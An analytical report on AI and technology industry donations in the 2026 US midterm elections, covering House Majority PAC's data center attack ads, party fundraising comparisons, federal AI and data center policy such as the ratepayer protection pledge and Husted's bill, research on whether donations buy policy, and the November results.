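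The donors include a director of Microsoft, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, and the president of a firm that is building a $4 billion data center campus in Texas. These gifts came from individuals rather than companies. The Microsoft director is probably Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and has long given heavily to Democrats, but it could be Penny Pritzker, another wealthy Democrat who has sat on that board.

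AMD, whose chief executive is Lisa Su, has a direct interest in data center construction because OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy six gigawatts of its processors over five years. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, reports that the deal should bring AMD tens of billions of dollars and that one gigawatt can power 750,000 homes. AMD gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, in early 2025, but Su gave money to a super PAC that was trying to take the House from Trump's party.

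The final FEC report before the election covered contributions through October 14. If Shaw counted only gifts made after the first ad, HMP received the $10 million in about three weeks.

The $10 million equaled less than 4 percent of the $272 million in advertising that House Majority PAC (HMP) had announced earlier in the year. But it would have paid for most of the advertising the group initially booked in three markets: $3.1 million in Toledo, $2.9 million in Dayton and $5.3 million in Grand Rapids. Those markets cover the districts of three Republicans whom HMP attacked over data centers.

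### What HMP's ads alleged

The first ad called Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin "Data Center Derrick" and said he had taken tens of thousands of dollars from the industry. The campaign of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, ran similar ads. *How Data Center Politics Are Rewriting The 3rd District Playbook* (Redman, 2026) reports that both the first ad and Cooke's ads cited Van Orden's vote for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's 2025 tax and spending law. The law contained tax breaks that data center developers had used over the past year. In 2025, local opposition had helped stop a proposed data center in Menomonie, which is in the district.

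Van Orden's campaign replied with a similar charge, pointing out that Cooke had worked with the Wisconsin Technology Council and the think tank Third Way, which have both supported data center projects.

HMP launched more ads on October 13. The table combines Shaw's description of the Van Orden ad with five targets listed in House Majority PAC's *HMP Launches New Ads*. Shaw also mentions ads against Republican candidates in South Carolina and Texas.

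| Republican | District | Money HMP cited | Vote or position HMP cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derrick Van Orden | Wisconsin's 3rd | Tens of thousands of dollars from the industry | The 2025 tax law |
| Bill Huizenga | Michigan's 4th | Nearly $200,000 from "data center interests" | An $80 billion tax break for data center developers |
| Derek Merrin | Ohio's 9th | Money from FirstEnergy and data center developers, no amount given | "Billions in corporate handouts" that raised electric bills |
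| Aaron Flint | Montana's 1st | $600,000 in spending by "Big Tech investors" | Support for data centers on a radio show, and for a law with tax breaks |
| Mike Lawler | New York's 17th | None | Billions in tax breaks for data center developers |
| Mike Turner | Ohio's 10th | None | Tax breaks for Big Tech and the data center industry |

Data centers were one theme among several. The October 13 release announced ads in 34 districts, and many of the ads dealt with health care, tariffs, the war in Iran or the Epstein files.

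The claim against Huizenga has the most specific figure. Companies may not give their own funds to a candidate, so the money must have come from company PACs and individuals. An established PAC can give a candidate up to $10,000 across a primary and general election, so reaching $200,000 in one cycle would take about 20 PACs giving the maximum. Huizenga entered Congress in 2011, and HMP gave no dates, so the total may cover many years. It may also include money from utilities and other businesses that profit from data centers without building them.

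The $80 billion is also uncertain. The Democratic Governors Association's *New Protect Our Wisconsin Ad Highlights Congressman Tom Tiffany’s Record* puts the tax break for data center operators in Trump's budget law at $68 billion. The two Democratic groups may have counted different years or different companies. One likely source of the benefit is a rule that lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, whether they buy servers, tractors or machine tools.

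A more serious problem with the ad is its suggestion that Huizenga voted as he did because of the donations. All but two House Republicans voted for the final law, including members who had received little from the industry. It was the main item on Trump's agenda, and both Huizenga and Van Orden would very probably have supported it without the donations. It is fair to hold them responsible for their votes, but HMP's evidence does not connect those votes to the money.

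The ad against Merrin must be about something else, because Merrin had served in the Ohio legislature and never in Congress. (HMP and Shaw both spell the first name "Derrick.") FirstEnergy is an electric utility that admitted in 2021 to bribing Ohio officials in connection with a state law subsidizing nuclear plants. In its release, HMP did not say which law Merrin voted for or how much the donors gave. This makes the charge the hardest of the six to check. The charge also treats a utility and data center developers as a single interest. They can be on the same side when a utility wants to sell more power, but they can disagree about who should pay for new power lines.

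Flint's case matters most for judging HMP's own donors. HMP said that investors who wanted to buy land in Montana for data centers had spent the $600,000 in ways that benefited Flint. The money was not a donation to Flint. HMP thus held a candidate responsible for outside money from people with a stake in the data center business, and the executives and investors who gave to HMP have a stake in it too.

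### Trump's allies made the same attack

Republicans did this as well, as Tom Tiffany had with the ads against "Data Center David" Crowley in Wisconsin. Trump's own political operation did it too. No Going Back PAC, the offshoot of MAGA Inc., sent voters in western North Carolina a mailer that accused Jamie Ager, the Democratic House candidate, of being "open to large AI data centers" and putting them "ahead of North Carolinians," according to Raw Story's *Trump operatives caught torching his ‘Golden Goose’ in misleading attack mailer* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the newsletter Popular Information.

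The mailer cited an April interview in which Ager said such projects "need to work for us, not the other way around." That could suggest he would accept some of them on the right terms, but in the same interview he praised the town of Canton for passing a moratorium. On October 8 he wrote on Facebook that data centers "are not good neighbors" and supported a one-year pause on construction. The mailer badly misrepresented his position by the time Popular Information reported on it a week later.

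No Going Back also ran a television ad about Jessica Killin, a Democratic House candidate in Colorado whose husband had helped start a lobbying firm. The ad accused her of "profiting off companies pushing for data centers." Among the firm's clients, The Colorado Sun found none that directly owned or ran a data center. Killin's campaign said she supported a moratorium on a proposed data center in El Paso County.

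Trump, meanwhile, was defending data centers to voters. In August he wrote that communities rejecting them were choosing to be "backwards and poor," and he later told TIME that he would like them in his county, though not necessarily "right next to my house." MAGA Inc. had also taken $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman. A voter in Ager's district could therefore receive a warning about data centers from a group whose parent organization's largest donors included one of OpenAI's leaders.

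The data center attack in that district came from the Republican side. In its October 13 ad there, HMP accused the Republican candidate, Jennifer Balkcom, of failing to deliver the recovery from Hurricane Helene.

### Technology money in other Democratic groups

Technology money also went to Democratic candidates and other Democratic groups. By August 2026, Tech Influence Watch had counted $536,805 from crypto and AI donors for Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and $528,400 for James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas.

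Reid Hoffman gave Lone Star Rising, a super PAC backing Talarico, $500,000 in January, $1 million in February and $10 million in June, according to FEC records reported by the Texas Tribune (2026). The June gift was the largest known technology gift in support of a Senate Democrat, and it made up nearly 80 percent of what the group raised from April to June. Lone Star Rising depended on Hoffman that quarter about as heavily as SLF depended on Musk in the next. Musk put about $168 million behind Ken Paxton, some 15 times Hoffman's total for Talarico.

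Sherrod Brown, who ran the best-known Democratic campaign against data centers, received a much smaller gift. The technology investor Vinod Khosla gave Brown's campaign $5,000 in October 2025, according to Citation Needed, the publication behind Tech Influence Watch. Khosla's venture capital firm was an early investor in OpenAI. He gave the same amount that day to Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina, while his colleague Keith Rabois gave $7,000 each to the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Tom Kean Jr. Brown raised tens of millions of dollars, so the $5,000 almost certainly did not affect his ads.

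Some of the industry's other links to Democrats are more about access than elections. Helen Milby raises money for the New Democrats, a coalition of moderate House members, and runs a nonprofit that connects technology executives with Congress. *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech* (Shaw, 2026) reports that she also advises Chamber of Progress, an industry-backed group that wants to shape the party's AI agenda.

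Groups connected with the Congressional Black Caucus took $1.6 million from large technology companies before the caucus had settled its position on data centers. *Black Caucus Groups Take $1.6 Million From Big Tech* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the groups hosted executives from Meta and the power companies Exelon and Entergy at their conferences. Caucus aides also toured a data center with a think tank that had received funding from Google, Meta and Amazon.

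This money was much less than HMP received, but it may have given donors a better chance of influence, because HMP was already attacking the industry on television while the caucus was still deciding its position. A company can also pay for a conference from its own funds and have its executives meet the people who will write policy. These meetings do not show that the companies changed anyone's mind, and the caucus had other reasons to be interested, including jobs and power bills in its members' districts.

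Lawmakers can have a financial interest without receiving donations. Sludge also reported in October that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, held millions of dollars in data center stocks while helping to negotiate a bill that would limit court challenges to energy projects.

### One definition for both parties

Both parties' critics defined industry money broadly. HMP counted investors' outside spending against Flint, and Shaw counted executives, directors and investors as industry donors to HMP. The National Memo's article likewise reaches "millions" for the Republican Senate groups only by including executives' personal gifts.

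A strict definition of industry money, counting only gifts from the companies' own funds, would remove most of the scandal for both parties. It would exclude gifts from all three donors Shaw describes, from Musk and from the Brockmans, as well as everything HMP said Huizenga had received. Only the $6 million in company gifts to MAGA Inc. would still count.

The broad definition is more realistic because a founder's or director's wealth often depends on the business, but it has to apply to everyone. Tech Influence Watch comes closest to a single count, since it treats companies and their executives the same way whichever party they support. The table shows its August totals for the four main pairs of party groups. The third column excludes the $10 million that Musk had given to each of the two Republican super PACs.

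| Type of group | Republican | Republican without Musk | Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate super PAC | $17.2 million | $7.2 million | $5.5 million |
| House super PAC | $19.9 million | $9.9 million | $3.8 million |
| Senate party committee | $3.1 million | $3.1 million | $2.2 million |
| House party committee | $1.4 million | $1.4 million | $1.9 million |
| Total | $41.6 million | $21.6 million | $13.3 million |

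Republican groups received about three times as much as Democratic ones, or about 60 percent more excluding Musk's contributions. Democrats received more only among the House party committees. The gap was wider between the two national committees, which the table leaves out. The Republican National Committee had received $6.8 million, while the Democratic National Committee does not appear among the recipients of $450,000 or more.

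These totals include cryptocurrency money, which has little to do with data centers. They also seem to leave out Hoffman. His $10 million gift to Lone Star Rising, made public in July, would have put that group among the site's ten or so largest recipients, but the group is not on the August list. If Musk counts as a technology donor because he owns xAI, Hoffman should count too, as an AI investor and a director of one of the largest data center builders.

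After correcting for that and adding the later gifts, Republicans received roughly seven times as much as Democrats. The Republican total is about $252 million, which adds to the table Musk's $158 million to SLF in September and $10 million to Paxton's super PAC, as well as $42 million in technology money for MAGA Inc. The Democratic total is about $35 million, which adds to the table Hoffman's $11.5 million for Lone Star Rising and the $10 million in Shaw's report.

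Without any of Musk's gifts or Hoffman's Texas gifts, the totals fall to about $59 million for Republicans and $23 million for Democrats. These figures are rough because the sources track different donors and neither total includes everyone who gave after August, but the difference is too large for these gaps to explain easily. Democrats still took enough technology money to make their attacks on Republican donors awkward.

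### The charge of hypocrisy

HMP's ads accused Van Orden, Huizenga and Merrin of taking the industry's money and then voting for what the industry wanted. HMP took industry money too, but a super PAC has no vote, and its ads attacked the industry. Its position on policy was also consistent with its party's record, since every House Democrat voted against the 2025 tax law.

HMP's attack on Huizenga was inconsistent about what a donation proves. If nearly $200,000 suggests that data center interests bought his support, voters have reason to ask what $10 million bought from HMP, a group allied with the House Democratic leadership. If HMP's donors had innocent reasons for giving, Huizenga's may have too.

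HMP has made no known public reply to Shaw's report. Its defenders could say that the donors had other motives. This is easy to believe of Hoffman, a committed Democrat with reason enough to help the party win the House, who was already paying to support Talarico in January, months before HMP's ads. Su's gift is harder to interpret because AMD had earlier given $1 million to MAGA Inc. A company might give to both sides to have allies in power whichever party won, but Su may just have preferred the Democrats.

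A group can also take a donor's money and work against the donor's interests. HMP spent heavily to make data centers less popular, which is hard to explain if its donors controlled its message. But HMP used the ads in the table to complain about tax breaks, donations and utility bills, and its descriptions of them mention no promise to stop construction. House Democrats could win on these ads and then pass rules that large companies would find tolerable. The donors might accept a few weeks of hostile ads in return for good relations with the leaders who would decide which bills reached the House floor. There is no evidence that anyone made such a bargain, but the ads alone don't rule it out.

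The most practical defense of taking the money is that refusing it would have left Republicans with a larger advantage. The $10 million was more than six times what HMP had initially booked in Butte and Missoula, the two markets it listed for Montana, so it could have mattered in a close district. But this argument only justifies accepting the donations, not making other people's donations part of HMP's attack. The ads against Lawler and Turner criticized their votes without mentioning donors, and HMP could have used that approach everywhere at no extra cost.

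No Going Back does worse on the same test. HMP attacked Republicans for supporting a law that Democrats had opposed. No Going Back attacked Ager for being open to data centers, but Ager was by then calling for a pause, and Trump was urging communities to accept them. The group's message conflicted with its leader's policy and with the interests of its parent's donors. Its defenders could say that Trump had given Republicans permission to oppose data centers, but that does not make the claim about Ager accurate.

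Some Democrats wanted their party to be much more hostile to the industry. In September, Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for President Joe Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders, launched the super PAC Tomorrow Together. It spent $4 million on its first campaign, against Van Orden and three other House Republicans: Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Tom Barrett of Michigan. Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, says that all four had backed a failed attempt to block states from regulating AI.

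Some of the ads warned that chatbots could "groom" and manipulate children. Others linked the four Republicans' votes to data centers, lost jobs and even "the end of the world." According to the group's own polling, bans on state AI rules were even less popular than data center construction. Barrett's case shows why the broader message was useful to Democrats. He had already run an ad saying he had stood up to his party on data centers, so he could easily have answered a charge based only on those, but he had no such answer on state AI laws.

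Ganapathy said there was "zero risk to being anti-Big Tech CEO at this moment." He may have been right about voters, given how unpopular data centers were, but there was also a financial risk. That risk was smaller for a new group with a $4 million campaign than for HMP, which had planned to spend $272 million and was still taking large checks from technology executives. Flaherty was more cautious about the ads, calling them "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy."

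## What the donors wanted from Washington and what they received

The AI industry's most ambitious request to Congress in 2025 and 2026 was the ban on state AI laws, which Tomorrow Together used against four House Republicans. Data center builders also wanted lower taxes on equipment and faster permits and power connections. Trump and Republicans in Congress gave them much of that by the end of July 2025, but Congress twice refused to pass the ban.

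### The fight over state AI laws

Companies that sell one AI system nationwide would rather not follow different rules in each state. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

Supporters of a moratorium on state and local AI rules tried again that fall. S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Republican Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted one, possibly as part of the annual defense bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated that a ten-year moratorium would save the federal government $600 billion. The final defense bill did not include a moratorium.

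On December 11, 2025, six days before the Senate gave the defense bill final passage, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws, and they stay in force unless a court blocks them, so the order relied on lawsuits. It created a Justice Department task force, in operation from January 10, 2026, to challenge the laws as unconstitutional burdens on interstate commerce or as conflicting with federal law, The Next Web (2026) reported.

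The order had little to do with the disputes over data centers. Trump also asked for a draft law to override state AI rules, but the official text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), exempted state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. States would have kept control of zoning, their own tax breaks and electricity rates even if the AI companies had completely won the fight over state AI rules.

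In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By then House members had left to campaign. Leading the Future's donors, who had made national AI rules their main cause, went into the election without a federal law.

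### Tax breaks for equipment

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed on July 4, 2025, lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. The rule is permanent and covers equipment bought after January 19, 2025. Under the earlier schedule, businesses could have deducted 40 percent immediately in 2025, 20 percent in 2026 and nothing extra from 2027.

A company that buys $1 billion of servers in 2026 can deduct the whole sum at once under the new law, which cuts that year's tax by $210 million at the 21 percent corporate rate. Under the old schedule it would have deducted 20 percent immediately and a fifth of the remainder as ordinary first-year depreciation, a total of $360 million, which would have cut its tax by about $76 million. Total deductions over the life of the servers are the same either way, but the company pays $134 million less in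 the first year and more later, which works like an interest-free loan from the government. If it buys more equipment every year, it can keep putting off the higher payments.

Broad business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers lobbied for the rule. Republicans had already enacted a full deduction in Trump's 2017 tax law, but it began to phase out after 2022.

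OpenAI wanted more than this. In October 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote to the White House science office asking the administration to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. That credit reduces the total tax a company pays, so it is worth much more than taking a deduction sooner.

### Permits and power connections

On July 23, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. He told them to shorten environmental reviews, offer federal land for sites and look for ways to support projects financially. The order's reach was limited because most data centers are on private land and need approval mainly from local and state governments. It helps most with projects that use federal land or money, or need a federal permit to build on wetlands.

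Access to the grid was a more serious obstacle. In October 2025 the Energy Department told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, to speed up connections for data centers. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) notes that the 16-page directive never used the word "ratepayer."

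In June 2026 FERC gave PJM and the five other regional grid operators 60 days to defend their connection rules or revise them. It also wanted agreements under which data centers pay for the equipment that serves them, but it left it to the states to prevent costs from shifting among retail customers, according to Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising*. The orders did not by themselves connect any data center to the grid.

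Lobbying disclosures show that companies were working on these subjects. Larreal, Dayak and Lozada, in *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*, reviewed the filings for the last three months of 2025:

| Organization | Total lobbying, October to December 2025 | Relevant subjects it listed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $4 million | Data centers, grid modernization, energy production |
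| Google | $3.4 million | Foreign data centers, the electricity grid |
| Edison Electric Institute (utilities) | $2.33 million | Data center issues generally |
| Oracle | More than $2 million | Power generation for AI data centers |
| OpenAI | More than $1 million | Data centers, cloud computing and infrastructure |
| Data Center Coalition | More than $500,000 | Data centers ($50,000 of the total) |

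The sums cover everything each organization lobbied on, so only part went to data center policy. The law requires organizations to list the subjects they lobbied on but not the positions they took. Amazon's filing shows that its lobbyists raised data centers with lawmakers and administration officials, but not what they asked for. The Data Center Coalition also lobbied Trump and the Energy Department while FERC was considering the department's directive.

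When Larreal and colleagues asked how lobbyists had influenced the administration, a White House spokesperson said that Trump decides "based solely on what's best for the country."

### The ratepayer protection pledge

By early 2026 the administration was also trying to calm voters about electricity bills. On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The text, White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains five commitments:

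- Build, bring or buy enough new power for their data centers, and pay its full cost.
- Pay for the new power lines and other grid upgrades the data centers need.
- Negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power set aside for them whether they use it or not.
- Hire and train local people.
- Work with grid operators on reliability, and offer backup generators in a shortage when possible.

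The third commitment deals with the risk that a utility builds for a data center that never opens or soon closes. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might never materialize.

The pledge is not enforceable. Neither its text nor the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) sets a penalty, requires companies to report what they have paid, or assigns an agency to check compliance. Companies are to negotiate their rates "voluntarily." State commissions regulate what most utilities charge retail customers, and their national association, NARUC (2026), pointed out the day after the signing that preventing cost shifts is the states' responsibility.

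A commitment becomes binding once a state turns it into a rule or a utility puts it in a contract. Virginia's regulators did this in November 2025, before the pledge existed, by creating a separate class for customers that need at least 25 megawatts. These customers must sign contracts for at least 14 years. They must also pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generation, even if they use less. Ohio's regulators also require large new customers to pay construction costs.

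Trump expanded the pledge on July 23, 2026. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies had signed by then, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. The White House's later web page, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, lists more than 300 organizations. There, the White House argues that the longer list answers doubts about enforcement because the people who set, charge and pay electricity prices have now all made commitments. These commitments make it easier for states to write binding rules, because companies would have to publicly oppose what they have already promised. But signing still creates no penalty for breaking the pledge, and the independent commissioners who approve rates in most states do not have to follow a governor's promise.

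Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that companies that signed the pledge were already opposing legislation in the state that would "force them to deliver on their promises."

Even companies that kept every promise in the pledge could raise other people's bills by adding to demand in PJM's capacity auction, which reached its maximum price four months after the first companies signed. On the day of the signing, Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy experts thought the pledge was unlikely to protect consumers from all the increases.

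Trump promised that electricity prices would fall and said the pledge would give the companies "some PR help" against local opposition. In August, the NRSC asked the industry to do similar PR for itself.

### Husted's ratepayer bill

In September 2026, Republicans tried to put part of the pledge into law. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act. Jon Husted introduced a similar bill in the Senate and led the effort to pass the House version there.

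The bill used a 1978 law under which Congress can require state regulators to consider a policy without requiring them to adopt it. Each state would have had to examine whether data centers and other very large customers should pay for the grid upgrades they cause, starting within a year and finishing within two.

The House passed the bill 417–3 on September 16. The next day Husted asked the Senate to approve it without a vote, a request that a single senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected and offered a bill that would make large customers pay for the infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, blocked Heinrich's bill, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

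On September 30, in one of the Senate's last votes before the election, a motion to take up Husted's bill failed 57 to 43, three votes short of the 60 needed. All 53 Republicans and four Democrats voted for it. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) lists the Democrats as Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Ossoff was up for reelection in Georgia, where data centers had dominated the Republican primary for governor.

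Critics thought the Republican shift was cosmetic. In August, Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'* (2026) quoted the view that Republicans had simply noticed how "wildly unpopular" the industry's agenda was. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called Husted's bill "a fraud" and said, "They want it optional, which means zero."

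Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, made the same criticism from the free-market right. In Cato's *Data Center Ratepayer Measures Lack Enforcement, Cato Energy Expert Says*, he said that neither the pledge nor the bill had "much force behind it" and compared them to offering "thoughts and prayers." Fisher had no interest in helping Democrats win Ohio, and he wanted more competition in electricity markets instead of mandatory charges.

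Husted answered that the bill would at least make every state confront the question, and that almost the whole House had agreed on it. He called it "the only game in town" because nothing else could reach Trump's desk before the election. Majority Leader John Thune accused Democrats of blocking it to deny Republicans a win.

The critics were right that the bill would not have made any data center pay more unless a state chose to require it. Husted also overstated the bill's effect when he told the Senate that it would lower electricity prices. States would have had until late 2028 to finish their reviews, and at most they could have kept future costs off household bills. But "fraud" is a harsh word for a bill that nearly every House Democrat had just supported. Senate Democrats also knew that passing it could help Husted, and passing a weak bill would not have stopped them from trying to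 pass a stronger one later.

Husted also presented his bill as a way to keep construction going, arguing that communities would reject data centers if people thought every one raised their electricity bills. The legislation asked states to consider terms that the largest companies had already publicly accepted. Congress considered measures harder on the industry, including a national moratorium proposed in March by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to protect consumers' rates from data center costs. Neither measure became law before the election.

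### The case that the gifts caused the policy

The table sets the main federal actions beside technology gifts to Republican groups from around the same time.

| Date | Federal action | Nearby gift |
|---|---|---|
| January 21, 2025 | Trump announced Stargate | Tools for Humanity, $5 million to MAGA Inc. |
| July 1–4, 2025 | The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws; Trump signed the tax law | Musk, $5 million each to SLF and MAGA Inc. on June 27 |
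| July 23, 2025 | Trump's order on permits | None found |
| October 2025 | The Energy Department's directive to FERC | The Brockmans, $25 million to MAGA Inc. in September |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | Musk, $5 million to SLF in mid-December |
| March 4, 2026 | The ratepayer protection pledge | Andreessen, $750,000 to SLF on March 19 |
| June 2026 | FERC's orders to grid operators | None found |
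| September 30, 2026 | The Senate blocked Husted's bill | Musk, $158 million to SLF on September 9 and 23 |

The Brockmans' gift to Trump's super PAC fits the theory best. Greg Brockman's company wanted more data centers, and he was funding a campaign for national AI rules. Within three months of the gift, the administration had told FERC to speed up power connections and Trump had signed the order against state AI laws.

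Donors and their companies also had unusual access to the administration. Altman stood beside Trump at the Stargate announcement, and technology executives joined Trump to sign the ratepayer pledge. Claypool (2025) argues in *Robo-Trump* that money was an "undeniable factor" in the industry's power, and notes that a draft of the December order gave David Sacks, an AI investor working in the White House, a central role in choosing which state laws to challenge. Companies also paid for things Trump wanted that were unrelated to elections. Google, for example, agreed to put $22 million toward the new White House ballroom to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspension from YouTube.

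### The case that they did not

Trump and other Republican leaders held most of these positions before the donations. Trump called for a single national AI standard in a speech on July 23, 2025, two months before the Brockmans gave. The tax deduction dates to 2017. Helping data centers was also a bipartisan policy, since President Joe Biden, a Democrat, had signed an order offering federal land for AI data centers six days before leaving office.

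Some donors did not get what they wanted. Musk gave $10 million to SLF and MAGA Inc. while publicly fighting Trump's tax and spending bill, which Republicans passed a week later. The Republican-majority Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban on state AI laws, and the 99 included Cruz, who had been the ban's leading supporter there.

Companies also spend far more on lobbying than on super PACs. In the first nine months of 2025, Meta spent $19.8 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $14 million, Google's parent Alphabet $10.4 million, Oracle $8.7 million and Microsoft $6.9 million, according to Claypool. The total, almost $60 million, is about six times what all Big Tech and AI companies except Andreessen Horowitz gave federal super PACs over fifteen months. If these companies got favorable policies, their lobbying is a likelier explanation than their donations.

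That comparison works for companies but not for individuals. OpenAI reported a little over $1 million in lobbying for the last quarter of 2025, and at that rate the company would need about six years to spend what the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. in one month. Claypool's broad count of the technology industry's lobbying comes to $314 million for three quarters, so Musk's gifts were probably larger than the industry's lobbying in any single quarter of 2025. Gifts and lobbying can also work together if a donation makes it easier for a company to get a meeting.

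The evidence that Republicans already favored the industry is strong enough to reject the idea that the gifts created these policies. The gifts could still have affected how quickly Trump acted, or kept him from changing course. By August 2026, many Republican candidates had turned against data centers, but Trump kept defending them even though it hurt him somewhat politically. His position is consistent with owing something to donors, but also with believing that data centers would bring jobs and help the country compete with China.

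### What research on donations has found

Three well-known studies bear on the argument, although none of them examined gifts of $5 million or more to a super PAC.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group described these members as donors in its requests to 64 randomly chosen offices and as ordinary constituents in its requests to the other 127. Of the offices told they would be meeting donors, 12.5 percent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent of the rest.

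Because the information given to each office was randomly assigned, the difference is good evidence that donating itself increases access. But the numbers are small, eight offices against three, and the study measured meetings, not votes. The result is also hard to extend to Brockman or Musk. The head of a company planning hundreds of billions of dollars in construction can probably see a president without donating, so a large gift may add less access than a small one does for an ordinary voter. On the other hand, the people in the experiment got better treatment without anyone mentioning a large sum, and $25 million is much harder for a politician to ignore.

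*Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, concludes that most people donate because they enjoy taking part in politics and can afford it, not as an investment. Campaigns and parties spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. If donations reliably bought policy, companies should have given far more, yet most corporate PACs gave well below the legal limits. The paper also reviews about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against the donors' interests.

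The same puzzle applies to data centers. The $212 million in technology gifts to the three Republican groups equals about 0.03 percent of the $700 billion that five companies expected to spend on data centers in 2026. Musk's support for Republicans and Reid Hoffman's for Democrats also look more like political commitment than investment. But the study appeared seven years before super PACs existed, and it mostly concerned gifts that the law capped at low amounts, which may have been too small to change anything. And if donors can get results by threatening to spend, a low total is weak evidence that they have little influence.

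*Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, examines what companies gain when a candidate they backed wins. Companies tend to support likely winners, so simply comparing those that backed winners with those that backed losers would mislead. The paper therefore compares companies whose candidates barely won with companies whose candidates barely lost, since luck largely decides such races. If winning politicians rewarded their donors, the first group's share prices should have risen relative to the second's. The paper also tests whether share prices moved when the betting odds in a Senate race changed. Neither test found evidence that companies gained on average.

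This is the most direct evidence against the idea that corporate donations are a profitable investment. But the result is an average, so a few companies could still have gained a lot, and share prices may not react to a favor too small or uncertain for investors to notice. The donations in the study were also mainly limited gifts to individual candidates, while Musk gave to SLF in a fight for control of the whole Senate, where a change of majority could affect every company in the industry. The Brockmans' gift fits the study's design even less, because Trump was already president when they gave and no upcoming election would decide whether he could return the favor.

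## The November 2026 results and what the money achieved

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Two weeks later they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with one Senate race undecided, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Republicans had started with 53 senators, so Democrats needed a net gain of four seats and got eight. Franzen (2026) noted in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they won in Kansas, where the party had last won a Senate race in 1932.

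Almost all the money the big Republican groups spent therefore went to races they lost. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which uses FEC filings up to November 13, credits a group for money spent supporting a winner or attacking a loser. SLF earned credit for 3 percent of its $345.1 million, and No Going Back, the offshoot of MAGA Inc., for 4 percent of its $269.9 million. Texas PAC, which received from SLF a sum matching Elon Musk's September gifts, lost the one race on which it spent $181.9 million.

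### The most expensive Senate races

The table shows the four Senate races with the most outside money, using totals from PaidForPolitics' *Outside money in the 2026 elections*. Each total combines spending for a candidate with spending against the opponent. The second column gives Trump's 2024 winning margin in the state.

| State | Trump's margin in 2024 | Republican side | Democratic side | Winner |
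|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 13.7 points | $307.7 million | $109.2 million | James Talarico (D) |
| Ohio | 11.2 points | $257.5 million | $157.4 million | Sherrod Brown (D) |
| Michigan | 1.4 points | $171.8 million | $94.1 million | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Iowa | 13.2 points | $95.9 million | $103.7 million | Josh Turek (D) |

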